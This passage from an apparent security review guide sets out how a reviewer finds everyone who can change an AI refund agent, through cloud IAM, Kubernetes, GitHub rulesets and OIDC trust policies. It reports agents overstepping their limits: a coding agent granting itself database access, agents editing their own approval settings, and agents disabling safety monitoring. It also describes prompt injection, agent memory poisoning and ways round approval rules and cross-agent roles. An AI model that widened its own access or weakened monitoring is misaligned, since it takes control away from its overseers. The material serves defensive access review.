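A service account is also a resource with its own allow policy. Anyone who can edit that policy can grant themselves all three permissions, so they belong on the list even if they have none of them now. Inheritance applies here too, so someone who can create tokens for service accounts at project level can do so for every service account in the project, including any the shop creates later.

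Google's newer agent identities remove these routes. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, nobody can impersonate an agent identity or create long-lived keys for it. Google Cloud ties the agent's tokens to a certificate that lasts 24 hours, so a stolen token normally doesn't work outside the environment where the agent runs. A developer can turn off this protection when creating the agent, although Google strongly discourages it.

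An agent's effectiveIdentity field shows which kind of identity it has. If the field contains the name of a service account, the three permissions in the table are relevant. If it contains an agent identity, the reviewer can concentrate on who can edit the policies and who can replace the agent's code. Google's instructions show a developer creating an agent identity first and adding the code later with an update, so whoever is allowed to send that update decides what runs under the identity.

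Deleting an agent leaves the grants made to it in the policies. They have no effect, because a replacement agent gets a new identifier even if it has the same name and code. Kubernetes, however, identifies users by name, so an old grant can become active again. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can create a user with the same name as a deleted one receives the deleted user's rights.

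### The check against granting too much in Kubernetes

A Kubernetes installation, called a *cluster*, runs programs in units called *pods*, each under a service account. Companies can divide a cluster into *namespaces*, for example one for each team. A *role* lists permissions in one namespace, and a *cluster role* can apply to the whole cluster. A *binding* gives a role to users, groups or service accounts.

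Suppose the refund agent runs in the "refunds" namespace, where a team lead may create roles and bindings. She can read logs there but not secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. She can let the agent read logs, but Kubernetes blocks her from creating a role that allows reading secrets or binding the agent to an existing role that does.

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* sets out the rule (RBAC is short for role-based access control). If R is the set of permissions in a role and H is the set of permissions the person already has, Kubernetes lets the person create, edit or bind the role only if

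R ⊆ H

The permissions must also have the same scope. Permission to read secrets in one namespace doesn't allow someone to grant access to secrets in the whole cluster.

This makes the search shorter. To find who could let the refund agent read secrets by changing its role, the reviewer can start with people who may create roles or bindings and can read secrets themselves. The reviewer then adds anyone who has one of three *verbs*, the Kubernetes term for kinds of action in a permission:

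- **Escalate** lifts the check on roles. Someone who can edit the agent's role and has this verb can add any permission to it.
- **Bind** lifts the check on bindings. Someone who can create bindings and has this verb can give the agent a role with permissions that he lacks himself. A company can restrict the verb to named roles.
- **Impersonate** lets someone send requests as another user, group or service account. Kubernetes then applies the other account's permissions instead of the sender's. If that account can change the agent's role, so can the sender.

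Until recently, Kubernetes had no way to limit what someone could do while impersonating an account. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes a new option, on by default since version 1.36, that requires one permission to impersonate an account and another for each kind of action. A support engineer could then view pods as the refund agent without being able to delete them. However, if the new check fails, Kubernetes still accepts the older, unlimited permission, so a limited grant restricts someone only if the company also removes their unlimited one.

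The check can't apply to the first administrator, who has to grant permissions before anyone has them. Kubernetes handles this with a group called system:masters, whose members bypass all permission checks and keep their access even if roles or bindings are deleted. The reviewer therefore can't find all of these members by reading the bindings, and also has to ask who has a credential for the group.

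### Ways around the Kubernetes check

The check covers changes to roles and bindings, but people can gain permissions without changing either. The most common way is to create a pod. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can run them under any of its service accounts. For example, a junior developer who can create pods in the "refunds" namespace could start one under the refund agent's service account and use all its permissions.

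The built-in "edit" role allows this. Its holders can't view or modify roles, so a reviewer searching for people who manage access might reasonably leave them out. According to Kubernetes' documentation, they can gain the access of any service account in the namespace, and boundaries within a namespace should be treated as weak. Moving the refund agent to its own namespace would therefore protect it better than removing the developer's right to edit roles.

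Other permissions have similar effects:

- Someone who can create token requests for a service account can obtain a credential for it.
- Someone who can both request and approve client certificates can create one in another user's name.
- Someone who can list secrets can read their contents, which may include credentials for service accounts.
- Someone who can read a certain part of the interface to a machine (nodes/proxy) can run commands in every pod on that machine. Kubernetes' audit log doesn't record these commands.

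The last two look like permission to read, so a search for people who can write would miss them.

The built-in roles can also gain permissions without any change to who has the roles. An administrator can create a cluster role with a label that adds the new role's permissions to "edit" or "view" throughout the cluster. The check applies when she creates the new role, so she can't add permissions she lacks. But everyone who already has the built-in role receives the new permissions, and comparing bindings from before and after would show no difference.

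### Can an administrator grant more than they hold?

In Entra, an Agent ID Administrator can make someone the owner of a blueprint whose agents have permissions that the administrator lacks. The new owner can then add a credential and use those permissions. Entra limits which kinds of object the administrator can change and which permissions agents can have, but neither limit depends on the permissions the administrator already had.

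Google Cloud also lets administrators grant permissions they don't have themselves, unless a condition prevents it. Someone with setIamPolicy on a project can give the refund agent a role that they have never had themselves. Similarly, in AWS, a person who can write a role's policy can include permissions that their own policies don't give them.

Kubernetes is the exception, at least for changes to roles and bindings.

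| System | Can an administrator grant more than they hold? | What limits the administrator | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra | Yes | The kinds of object that the role covers | Entra applies the role to other objects, as in the Silverfort case |
| Google Cloud | Yes | The part of the hierarchy they administer, and a list of roles if the company sets one | The list includes a role that can change policies |
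| Kubernetes | No, by default | The permissions they already have | They have escalate, bind or impersonate, or can run pods under another account |

Lampson's access matrix includes both approaches. An object's owner can grant any right over it, as a Google Cloud project's administrator can. Someone who has a right with the copy flag can pass on only that right, which is close to the Kubernetes rule.

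Under the Kubernetes rule, if the team lead needs to give the refund agent access to secrets, the company must let her read secrets too or exempt her from the check. A Google Cloud administrator can manage access to the order database without being able to open it. He could give himself access, but he would first have to change a policy, which would leave a record. A team lead who is allowed to read secrets could do so without changing a policy.

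The main difference is that a reviewer can learn more about what access a person can grant from her current permissions in Kubernetes than in Entra or Google Cloud. In Entra or Google Cloud, an administrator who can't read customer records may still be able to let the refund agent read them, so the reviewer has to examine what the administrator can change. In Kubernetes, she couldn't grant that access by editing roles, but the reviewer still has to check whether she can start a pod.

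## Finding who can change an agent through its code repository

A developer with no account in AWS, Entra, Google Cloud or Kubernetes may still be able to change the refund agent by editing a file. Most companies keep an agent's files in a *repository*, a shared store that records every change and who made it. Suppose the shop's repository is on GitHub. It may contain four kinds of file that matter to a reviewer:

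- the agent's code
- its standing instructions
- the policies that limit it, if the shop writes them as code
- *workflows*, which are lists of steps that GitHub runs automatically, for instance to send new code to AWS

Developers usually work on a *branch*, a parallel copy of the files. To move a change to the main branch, a developer opens a *pull request*, colleagues read and approve it, and someone *merges* it. A workflow then signs in to AWS under the deployment role and updates the agent to match the files. The developer never signs in to AWS, so CloudTrail records only the deployment role.

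### Policies stored as code

If the refund policy is a file in the repository, a developer can raise the limit from $1,000 to $100,000 by changing one line. A search of the AWS account would find the deployment role, which can update the policy, but not the developers who can edit that line.

AWS's *Deployment roles* covers a sample agent platform that AWS customers deploy with the Cloud Development Kit (CDK), a toolkit that turns program code into CloudFormation templates. By default, CDK's setup gives AdministratorAccess to the role that carries out deployments, which lets someone who can change the deployed code change almost anything in the account.

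The sample replaces AdministratorAccess with three narrower policies. CloudTrail records from test deployments showed 36 necessary actions that had been missed when reading the code. A role with these policies can still write policies into any role whose name starts with the project's prefix, perform every AgentCore operation, weaken guardrails and turn off the logging of model calls. It can also attach any existing policy, including AdministratorAccess, to the project's roles. AWS suggests restricting which policies it can attach, but leaves this for a later round of tightening.

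Keeping policies as code makes changes easier to review, since each one appears in a pull request with an author and an approver. But an engineer who can call UpdatePolicy in AWS can raise the limit without editing the file, so the reviewer has to compare the file with the live policy and list the people who can change either.

### What to look up

For each repository that holds part of the agent, the reviewer answers six questions:

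| Question | Where to look | Who is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to a branch? | The repository's access settings | Organisation owners, apps, and keys that programs use |
| Who can approve a pull request? | The branch rules and the code owners file | Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, if an administrator lets it approve |
| Who can merge? | The branch rules | Programs that merge through GitHub's API |
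| Who can bypass the rules? | The bypass list of each ruleset, and the classic branch protection settings | Administrators, whom classic protection exempts by default |
| Who can edit the rules? | Repository and organisation roles | People with a custom role |
| Who can change secrets, deployment environments and runners? | Repository and organisation settings | Whoever maintains the machines that run workflows |

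Write access is the first thing to check because most of the other powers require it. In an organisation's repository, a person can get write access directly, through a team, or through a default that applies to every member. The organisation's owners have full access to all its repositories.

### Approvals and code owners

A company can require one or more approvals before anyone merges a change to the main branch. GitHub counts only approvals from accounts with write access, and nobody can approve their own pull request. Unless the rules cancel approvals when the code changes, a developer can get a harmless change approved and then add a different one to the same pull request without losing the approval.

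A file called CODEOWNERS assigns parts of a repository to people or teams. The shop could assign the refund policy to the finance team, and GitHub would then ask finance to review any pull request that changes it. Finance's approval is mandatory only if a branch rule requires approval from code owners. If a line in the file names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too. Otherwise, two developers could remove finance's entry in one pull request and raise the refund limit in the next, with each change properly approved.

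The approver may also be an AI system. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports that agents start 40% of pull requests, which gives companies a reason to automate some reviewing. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval can count towards the required approvals. The option is off by default. Enterprise, organisation and repository administrators can control it, and repository administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve.

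With this option on, one person might be able to change the refund agent alone. GitHub doesn't let developers approve changes they asked its coding agent to make, but they may be able to merge a change if Copilot's reviewer approves the pull request instead. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by its coding agent, and its September announcement includes no exception for them. The coding agent's documentation still lists human review as a requirement. Whoever is checking access should test in a spare repository whether Copilot's approval is enough.

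Copilot also misses many problems. GitHub's post *More agents, fewer blind spots* (2026), which Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reproduces, estimates that the three versions of its reviewer found between 57% and 67% of real issues, most of them ordinary programming faults. A higher refund limit is valid code, and an AI reviewer may have no way to know that finance never agreed to it.

The list should also include anyone who can influence Copilot's reviews. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's reviewer has followed relevant instructions in AGENTS.md, the repository's instruction file for AI agents, since June. Someone who can edit that file could tell the reviewer to ignore changes to refund limits. The safest choice is to keep Copilot from approving changes to policies, workflows and instruction files.

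### How GitHub combines branch rules

GitHub has two systems for protecting branches. Classic *branch protection* applies one rule to a branch. A *ruleset* is a named list of rules, and several rulesets can apply to the same branch. GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that if a branch has both, GitHub enforces all the rules and uses the strictest version of each. Its example is a branch with three sources of rules:

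| Source | Approvals required |
|---|---|
| Repository ruleset | 3 |
| Classic branch protection | 2 |
| Organisation ruleset | 1 |

A pull request to this branch needs three approvals. A *bypass actor* is a person, team or app that is exempt from a repository's protection rules. In a ruleset, the exemption covers only that ruleset, so the number of approvals a person p needs is

needed(p) = max { aᵢ : p cannot bypass source i }

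where aᵢ is the number that source i requires. Someone who can bypass only the repository ruleset still needs two approvals. If classic protection also exempts them, they need one.

Classic protection exempts a repository's administrators unless someone turns that exemption off, whereas a ruleset exempts only the actors on its bypass list, which starts empty.

The reviewer should also check that each ruleset is active. A ruleset in "Evaluate" mode records violations but doesn't block them, and a disabled one does neither. On GitHub's free plan, rulesets are available only for public repositories, so a small company with a private repository may have no enforced rules.

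### An administrator who isn't on the bypass list

Suppose the shop has a repository ruleset that requires two approvals for the main branch, and only the release team is on its bypass list. A repository administrator, like a developer, can't merge an unapproved change while that ruleset applies. But anyone with admin access to a repository can edit its rulesets, so the administrator can add himself to the bypass list, merge the change and remove himself. He could also disable the ruleset for a minute. Anyone with a custom role that includes the "edit repository rules" permission can do the same.

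The bypass list shows only who is exempt now, so the reviewer also has to count everyone who can edit it. The administrator can edit the list, and so can indirectly change the refund agent.

A repository administrator can't weaken a ruleset set at the organisation level. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*, only organisation owners and people with a particular organisation permission can manage one, so a repository administrator can't edit its bypass list or turn it off. Adding a looser ruleset to the repository has no effect because the strictest version of a rule applies. If the organisation requires one approval and the repository requires two, the administrator can reduce the requirement to one but no further.

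A repository administrator may still be able to get around an organisation's ruleset. Since May 2026, administrators have been able to rename a branch that the ruleset covers, but GitHub blocks the rename if any of the organisation's rules would stop applying. An organisation can also apply a ruleset to repositories whose names match a pattern, so the reviewer should check whether an administrator can rename the repository so that it no longer matches. And a branch ruleset doesn't stop the administrator from changing secrets or deployment environments.

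To check whether someone has already changed the rules, a reviewer can look at GitHub's ruleset history, which covers the last 180 days. A separate page, Rule Insights, lists the times someone bypassed a ruleset. It won't show a bypass if an administrator disabled the ruleset instead, because GitHub doesn't evaluate disabled rulesets. GitHub also lets staff download old versions of a ruleset as files, but these leave out the bypass list, so a reviewer who compares two of them will miss an added bypass actor.

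### Rules for particular files

Branch rules take effect when a change reaches a protected branch. A *push ruleset* applies earlier, to every branch, and can block any change to named files. GitHub offers them for private and internal repositories on its Enterprise Cloud plan. A developer who needs to change a blocked file can ask a designated group for an exemption, and the request expires after seven days.

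In its guidance on governing agents, GitHub recommends rulesets for the files that shape how AI agents behave. These include the files that define an agent's skills or list its outside tools, AGENTS.md, and copilot-setup-steps.yml, which prepares the machine before GitHub's coding agent starts work. GitHub notes that one edit to such a file can affect many sessions. If the shop uses the coding agent to maintain the refund agent, people who can edit these files can influence the refund agent's code without writing any of it.

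### Coding agents as bypass actors

On 13 November 2025, GitHub began letting companies add its coding agent to the bypass lists of rulesets. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, the agent couldn't comply with some rules, such as a requirement that developers sign their commits (a *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a signature shows who made it). GitHub disabled the agent in any repository with a rule it couldn't meet, so a company with such a rule had to relax it for everyone or do without the agent. With the exemption, the company could use the agent and keep the rule for people.

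That example is out of date. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the renamed agent now signs every commit and can work in repositories that require signatures. A company that made an exemption only to let the agent work in such repositories can now delete it, but may forget to.

An old exemption may also cover more than its author intended. If the signing rule is in the same ruleset as the rule that requires two approvals, the agent is exempt from both. A company that still needs an exemption, perhaps because the agent can't follow the company's commit message format, should put the formatting rule in a separate ruleset and exempt the agent only from that ruleset.

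On 7 May 2026, GitHub made a similar change for individual accounts. Administrators can now add a single user to the bypass list of a repository ruleset, where they previously had to create a team or role for that person. GitHub presents this as a way to skip a step, but it can also improve security, because a team created for one person may later gain members who inherit the exemption. But a team's manager would probably remove an employee who changed jobs, while a direct entry stays until someone edits the ruleset. GitHub says companies can also add service accounts, in which case the reviewer has to find everyone who can use the account's credentials.

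Such an account can use its exemption without anyone clicking a button. In October, GitHub (2026) released an interface that lets programs merge pull requests and, if they have permission, bypass the rules.

A short bypass list of people is often reasonable, since someone may have to fix a broken refund agent at night when no colleague is awake to approve the change. The case for exempting an agent from approval rules is much weaker, because an agent rarely has an urgent reason to skip approval, and anyone who can give it work may be able to benefit from its exemption. GitHub provides a setting that exempts agents' changes from existing checks or rulesets, but its own guidance calls this an "anti-pattern".

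### What GitHub's coding agent may do

The agent has other limits, which apply whether or not it is a bypass actor. GitHub lists them in its documentation on the agent's risks:

| Action | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Start work | Only users with write access can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else |
| Push code | It can push to one branch, either a new one or the branch of a pull request where someone mentions it |
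| Approve or merge | It can do neither |
| Run workflows on its changes | Someone with write access has to approve the run |

Because the agent can't merge, a bypass entry gives it less power over the main branch than the same entry would give a developer. The entry can still matter on other branches. Suppose the shop tests new versions of the refund agent on a protected "staging" branch and opens a weekly pull request from there to the main branch. If a developer mentions the agent on that pull request, the agent can write to "staging". The ruleset would normally require an approval first, but an agent with a bypass entry could push without one.

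In this example, the developer also has to start the agent. But GitHub offers automations that run the agent on a schedule or in response to events in the repository, so the reviewer should list who can create or edit them. According to GitHub, another new feature, Agent Merge, has Copilot fix failing workflows and merge conflicts that hold up a pull request. A company that uses it should check who or what completes the merge.

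Repository administrators can remove the last limit in the table, the requirement that a person approve workflows for the agent. GitHub introduced this option in March 2026 because waiting for approval delays the test results the agent depends on (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns in its instructions for the setting that unreviewed code from the agent may gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets. The risk can extend to the cloud account, depending on how workflows sign in.

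### How a workflow takes on a cloud role

Companies used to store a long-lived AWS key in GitHub for their workflows, and some still do. Anyone who obtained the key could use it from anywhere until somebody revoked it. *OpenID Connect*, a standard for proving identity between services, lets a workflow sign in without a stored key:

1. A job in the workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. The workflow file must give the job a permission called "id-token: write". Despite its name, this permission doesn't let the job change anything in the repository.
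2. GitHub signs a token and gives it to the job. The token includes an expiry time, an *audience* (the service that should accept it) and a *subject*, a line of text that describes where the job came from.
3. The job sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants.
4. AWS checks the signature and expiry time, then compares the audience and subject with the conditions in the role's trust policy.
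5. If they match, AWS gives the job temporary credentials for the role, and the job uses them to deploy the agent.

The example token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* expires five minutes after GitHub issues it. A stolen token is therefore useful only briefly, but anyone who can run a suitable workflow can get a new one. The fourth step determines whether write access to the repository also gives someone access to the cloud.

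### Loose and tight conditions

For a job on the main branch of the shop's repository, the subject would be:

`repo:shop/refund-agent:ref:refs/heads/main`

In its guide for AWS, GitHub shows conditions that require an exact subject and one that ends in a wildcard. Applied to the shop's deployment role, they would have very different effects:

| Subject that the trust policy accepts | Which jobs can take on the role | Who can therefore change the agent |
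|---|---|---|
| `repo:shop/refund-agent:*` | Any job in the repository | Everyone with write access |
| `repo:shop/refund-agent:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch | People who can get a change into the main branch, with or without approval |
| `repo:shop/refund-agent:environment:production` | Jobs that name the "production" environment | People who can satisfy, bypass or edit that environment's rules |

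The first condition makes the approval rules almost irrelevant. A developer can create a branch, add a workflow that requests the deployment role, and push it. GitHub runs the version of the workflow on that branch, and AWS accepts the token because the wildcard matches every branch. The developer can then change the refund limit without opening a pull request.

With the second condition, AWS refuses the same token because its subject names the wrong branch. The developer first has to get the workflow into the main branch, where the rulesets apply. People who can bypass or edit those rulesets are still modifiers, but other developers need a colleague's approval.

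The coding agent's workflow setting matters much more under the loose condition, because the wildcard also matches the agent's own branch. If an administrator has removed the approval step for the agent's workflows, code that nobody has read could take on the deployment role.

### Conditions on an environment

An *environment* in GitHub is a named place to deploy to, such as "production", with its own secrets and protection rules. When a job names an environment, GitHub puts the environment's name in the subject in place of the branch, so AWS can't use the subject to check which branch the job is on. The third condition can therefore be the tightest of the three or nearly as loose as the first.

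The environment's own rules have to restrict which branches can use it. If they allow deployments only from the main branch, a job on another branch can't use the environment. Without such rules, a developer can name "production" in a workflow on any branch and get a token that matches the trust policy. GitHub automatically creates an environment when a workflow names one that doesn't exist, so a trust policy that refers to a deleted environment is also unsafe.

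Repository administrators can edit these rules, and by default they can also skip them when they deploy. An organisation-level branch ruleset doesn't prevent either.

For a long time, AWS customers could not use the subject to require both a specific branch and a specific environment. According to the consultancy Classmethod, this is because the subject contains only one of the two, and a policy can't list the same kind of condition twice. Since January 2026, AWS has accepted conditions on other parts of the token, including the repository's numeric ID, the ID of the user who started the workflow and the type of machine it runs on. GitHub's guide still lists these conditions as unavailable in AWS, so a reviewer who relies on the guide might overlook a condition that makes a loose-looking trust policy safe.

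### Names that change hands

The subjects in the table identify the repository by name, and names can pass to new owners. If the shop gave up the name "shop" on GitHub, someone else could register it, create a repository called "refund-agent" and get tokens with the same subjects. AWS would accept those tokens until the shop changed its trust policy.

To prevent this, GitHub (2026) added permanent ID numbers to the subject:

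`repo:shop@123456/refund-agent@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`

Repositories created, renamed or transferred to a new owner after 15 July 2026 use this format automatically. Others keep the previous format unless the company opts in, so the reviewer has to check which format each repository uses.

The change can also lead staff to loosen a trust policy. When a company renames an old repository, its subjects switch to the new format, and an exact condition in the policy no longer matches them. An engineer under pressure to restore deployments might replace the condition with a wildcard and forget to tighten it later.

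Companies can also customise the subject. If a job's subject contains only the repository owner's name, every repository with that owner and setting will match the same trust policy. It is safer for the subject to name a shared workflow that a central team maintains. A trust policy that requires this workflow stops the shop's developers from writing their own deployment steps, but they can still change the code it deploys. The central team can then change the refund agent too, so it belongs on the list even if none of its members has write access to the shop's repository.

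### Secrets and runners

If a workflow uses a stored key instead of a token, a person may be able to use the key without permission to view it. GitHub hides stored secrets in its settings but gives them to workflows that use them. A developer who can edit a workflow on any branch can usually make it use a repository secret. An environment secret is safer because a job must satisfy the environment's rules before it receives the secret.

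Someone who can replace a secret can also affect the agent. If the secret is the key the refund agent uses to reach its order database, a new value could connect the agent to a different database.

GitHub runs workflows on machines called *runners*. Its own runners are virtual machines that it destroys after each job. Some companies use their own machines instead, and whoever administers one can read the tokens and cloud credentials of any job that runs there. If a runner is reused, malware left by one workflow could collect the credentials of the next, so GitHub recommends using each runner for only one job. The reviewer should list everyone who administers a runner that can run the deployment workflow, and everyone who can add a runner or choose which one the workflow uses.

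### Where GitLab differs

The six questions also apply to GitLab, another code-hosting service, but the answers are in different places. GitLab calls pull requests "merge requests" and usually keeps its automated steps in a single file. A protected branch has one list of who may merge and another of who may push directly. Anyone on the second list can skip the merge request, so the reviewer should treat that list much like a bypass list. People with the Maintainer role can normally change both lists, as a repository administrator can on GitHub.

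On some paid GitLab plans, a group of projects can have rules that the maintainers of a single project can't edit. GitLab stores some of these rules as code in a separate project. The reviewer has to repeat the search there, because someone who can merge a change into that project can alter the approval rules for the refund agent's code.

GitLab's identity tokens differ from GitHub's in their subject, which by default names the project and branch even when a job uses an environment. A trust policy that requires the main branch therefore still checks the branch for those jobs. A wildcard in place of the branch is as risky as it is on GitHub.

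## How agents gain permissions when they or their users can change access

Some of the modifiers these searches find will be agents. A company may let a coding agent edit its deployment files or a help-desk agent handle requests for access to shared folders. When an agent holds a modification right, the reviewer also has to list everyone who can get the agent to use it.

### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 paper about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where it saved their debugging output, and one chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

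Hardy's user could mislead the compiler only through a file name, but an agent may act on an instruction anywhere in the text it reads. If the agent holds a modification right, anyone allowed to give it work may be able to use that right, and so may the author of any email, web page or document it opens.

The agent's users can therefore indirectly change whatever the agent can change. The outside authors are harder to list because many have no account in the company's systems. A reviewer can instead record the channel they use, such as "anyone who can email the help desk".

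### An agent that can edit groups

Suppose the shop introduces a help-desk agent that can add accounts to, or remove them from, any group in the company directory. Staff use it to join mailing lists and get access to shared folders. One of the groups is "refund maintainers", whose four members may edit the refund policy. All 300 employees may message the agent, and it also reads emails sent to the help desk.

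| Whose instruction the agent follows | What the agent does | Who gains what |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | Adds her to refund maintainers | She can raise the refund limit herself |
| A contractor about to leave | Adds a second account that he controls | He can still edit the policy after the shop closes his first account |
| An outsider who emails the help desk | Adds an employee's account whose password he has stolen | He can edit the policy through that account |
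| A user of the refund agent | Adds the refund agent to a group that may read the order database | Everyone who uses the refund agent may be able to ask it about any order |
| Any of these people | Adds the help-desk agent itself to the cloud administrators | Everyone who can instruct the help-desk agent may be able to use the administrators' permissions |

An outsider gains less if he controls no account in the directory that he could add to the group. He could still have the agent remove all four maintainers, and then nobody could correct the policy until an administrator restored them.

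Before the shop introduced this agent, a reviewer would have listed the four maintainers and the people who manage their group. Now all 300 employees belong on the list, although neither the refund policy nor the AWS account has changed.

Withdrawing the clerk's right to message the agent doesn't remove her from the group. If she then raises the limit, the record shows an authorised maintainer editing a policy. Only the directory's log shows that she became a maintainer when the help-desk agent's account added her to the group.

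Removing someone from a group can also increase their permissions, for instance if a "contractors" group has a policy that denies its members access to payment systems.

Changing a group's members can also change who approves edits. Suppose the finance team has to approve edits to the refund policy on GitHub, and the shop fills that team from a group in its directory. The clerk could have the agent add a friendly colleague who will approve her change, without joining the group herself.

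The shop could tell the agent in its standing instructions to add people only with their manager's consent. The model may follow this nearly every time, but AWS and the training organisation SANS regard such instructions as suggestions, according to *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Users have sometimes been able to run an agent's tools without the model deciding to use them. AWS (2026) disclosed that callers of the AgentCore harness, a managed service that runs an agent's model and tools, could do this by putting a tool request in their own message. AWS has rejected such requests since 31 July 2026. Before then, callers could reach only the tools set up on that harness, so the possible damage depended on what those tools could do. A harness with a tool for editing groups would have been among the worst cases.

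### When the agent has only the requester's permissions

The clerk's request fails if the directory checks her permissions as well as the agent's. Let A be the set of changes the agent may make, and P(u) the set that user u may make. An agent that acts under its own account can make any change in A for anybody. An agent that acts for the user can make only the changes in

A ∩ P(u)

The clerk may not edit the refund maintainers group, so the directory refuses. The group's manager can still use the agent to add someone.

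To check the clerk's permissions, the directory needs proof that the request comes from her, such as a token she received when she signed in. If the agent signs in under its own account and just writes her name in the request, the directory checks only the agent's permissions. A reviewer can test this in a separate test directory by having an ordinary user ask the agent for a change she isn't allowed to make. The refusal should come from the directory, because if only the model refuses, a differently worded request might succeed.

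Checking the requester's permissions stops the clerk, but not someone who puts instructions in an email. Suppose the group's manager asks the agent to summarise her inbox. The agent has her permissions while it reads, so if it follows an emailed instruction to add an account to the group, the check will allow the change. An agent that runs every night has no requester, so the company has to choose an account for it, and the original problem returns if that account can edit every group.

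For agents that act under an execution role, AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, written while the service was in preview, gives a related rule. The role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the agent. If E is the set of the role's permissions, this means

E ⊆ P(u) for every user u

so the user with the fewest permissions sets the limit. If engineers share an agent with a trainee, its role may start to break the rule although nobody has edited the role.

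Taken literally, the rule would forbid the shop's refund agent, which exists to pay refunds that the clerk can't pay herself. The shop chose to give the clerk that much power, and the gateway keeps each refund under $1,000. The help-desk agent also exists to do things its users can't do, but it has no such limit. Its unrestricted right to edit groups lets a user gain whatever permissions the most powerful group has.

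### Agents that can change their own access

An agent may gain permissions with no attacker involved. Suppose the shop's coding agent runs under a role that can write policies for every role in the project, including its own. An engineer asks it to repair a failed sales report. The agent finds it isn't allowed to read the order database, adds the missing permission to its role and finishes the job. Unless somebody removes the permission, anyone who later uses the agent may be able to read the database through it.

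The reviewer checks for this by asking who can change the agent's role and considering the agent itself as a candidate. The grant is easy to overlook because it is more likely to use a wildcard than to name the agent's own role.

Settings outside the cloud account can have the same effect. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that some coding agents could edit their own settings files, or those of another coding agent on the same computer, to allow more actions without a person's approval. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

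### Agents that can change other agents

An agent can have the right to modify another agent without anyone deciding that it should. In April 2026, Unit 42 described how AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit gave agents this right through the broad execution role it created for each new agent. An agent needed access only to its own memory, its own image and perhaps one code interpreter, but the role used wildcards that covered all such resources in the account. Unit 42 called this "Agent God Mode".

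| What the role allowed | What an agent could do with it | Kind of right over the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calling any agent | Give work to an agent with more permissions | Use |
| Running code in any code interpreter | Act with that interpreter's permissions | Use, though the code may be able to modify agents |
| Downloading any container image | Read another agent's code and settings | Neither |
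| Reading any agent's memory | See other people's conversations | Neither |
| Writing to any agent's memory | Change what another agent relies on in later tasks | Modification |

Suppose the shop launched both its refund agent and its product-description agent with this toolkit. A marketing employee who may use only the description agent could tell it to call the refund agent, and so request refunds under $1,000. This would give her a use right she was never meant to have, but only for as long as she can reach the description agent.

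With the right to write to memory, she could have a more lasting effect by having the description agent store a note in the refund agent's memory saying that customers who mention a certain phrase need no receipt. The refund agent might then follow the note when handling later requests from people she has never met, though the gateway's limit would still apply.

Memory writes are easy to misclassify because an agent has to write to its own memory to do its ordinary work. Writing to another agent's memory uses the same operation, so only the resource named in the policy shows whether the agent can do that too. A reviewer who sorts permissions by operation name will treat permission to modify every agent in the account as part of normal use.

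Separating memory can limit the damage. In an earlier experiment, Unit 42 used prompt injection to alter the memory of a travel assistant it had built on Bedrock. Each user had a separate memory, so a false entry could affect only one user. The toolkit's role did not separate agents in this way.

Even with this role, an attacker needs the identifier of another agent's memory to reach it. Unit 42 downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it, so permission to read the image made the right to modify the memory usable. Its article demonstrates downloading the image and finding the identifier, but describes changing the memory only as something an attacker could do next.

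Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS replied that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation that they are meant for development and testing. The warning doesn't change roles that companies have already created. Mitigant, a security company, has built a repeatable test of the weakness. Its *AgentCore or AgentSore* points out that companies that missed the warning may have these roles in production, and recommends that users move from the toolkit to AWS's newer command-line tool.

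The newer tool has had a related flaw. When it imported an existing Bedrock agent, it copied the agent's instructions for working with other agents into a new source file. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026), someone in the same account could write those instructions so that part of them became code in the file. Someone with permission to edit that one text field could therefore control what the imported agent's program did.

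Companies also connect agents deliberately. In another study, Unit 42 used an AWS sample application for managing energy use, in which a supervisor agent passes work to three collaborators. The researchers found a way for a user to send instructions through the supervisor to the collaborators and their tools. Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all of their attacks, so anyone who can weaken the guardrail can also make the three collaborators less safe.

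An attacker who can't change an existing agent may be able to create a new one. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a single phishing link could have let an attacker hijack ChatGPT's builder for workspace agents and create malicious ones. It is therefore worth checking who is allowed to create agents, even if none of those people can edit existing ones.

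### Code interpreters with their own roles

An agent may not need its own right to change access if it can call a service that has that right. A code interpreter on AgentCore has an execution role separate from the agent's. Unit 42 explains that code the agent sends to the interpreter runs with the interpreter's permissions.

Suppose the shop's data team uses an interpreter to prepare monthly reports. The interpreter's role can read all sales records. It can also write policies for any role in the account, because an engineer once used it to set up test agents and never removed the permission. The product-description agent can't change policies directly, but its wildcard grant lets it run code in every interpreter. Someone who can instruct that agent could have it run code in the data team's interpreter to change the refund agent's role. A search for principals that can write policies would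 find the interpreter's role but miss the product-description agent.

The reviewer therefore has to add up permissions across services. If own(a) is the set of permissions in agent a's role, and s₁ to sₙ are the services in which it can run code, then

reach(a) = own(a) ∪ reach(s₁) ∪ … ∪ reach(sₙ)

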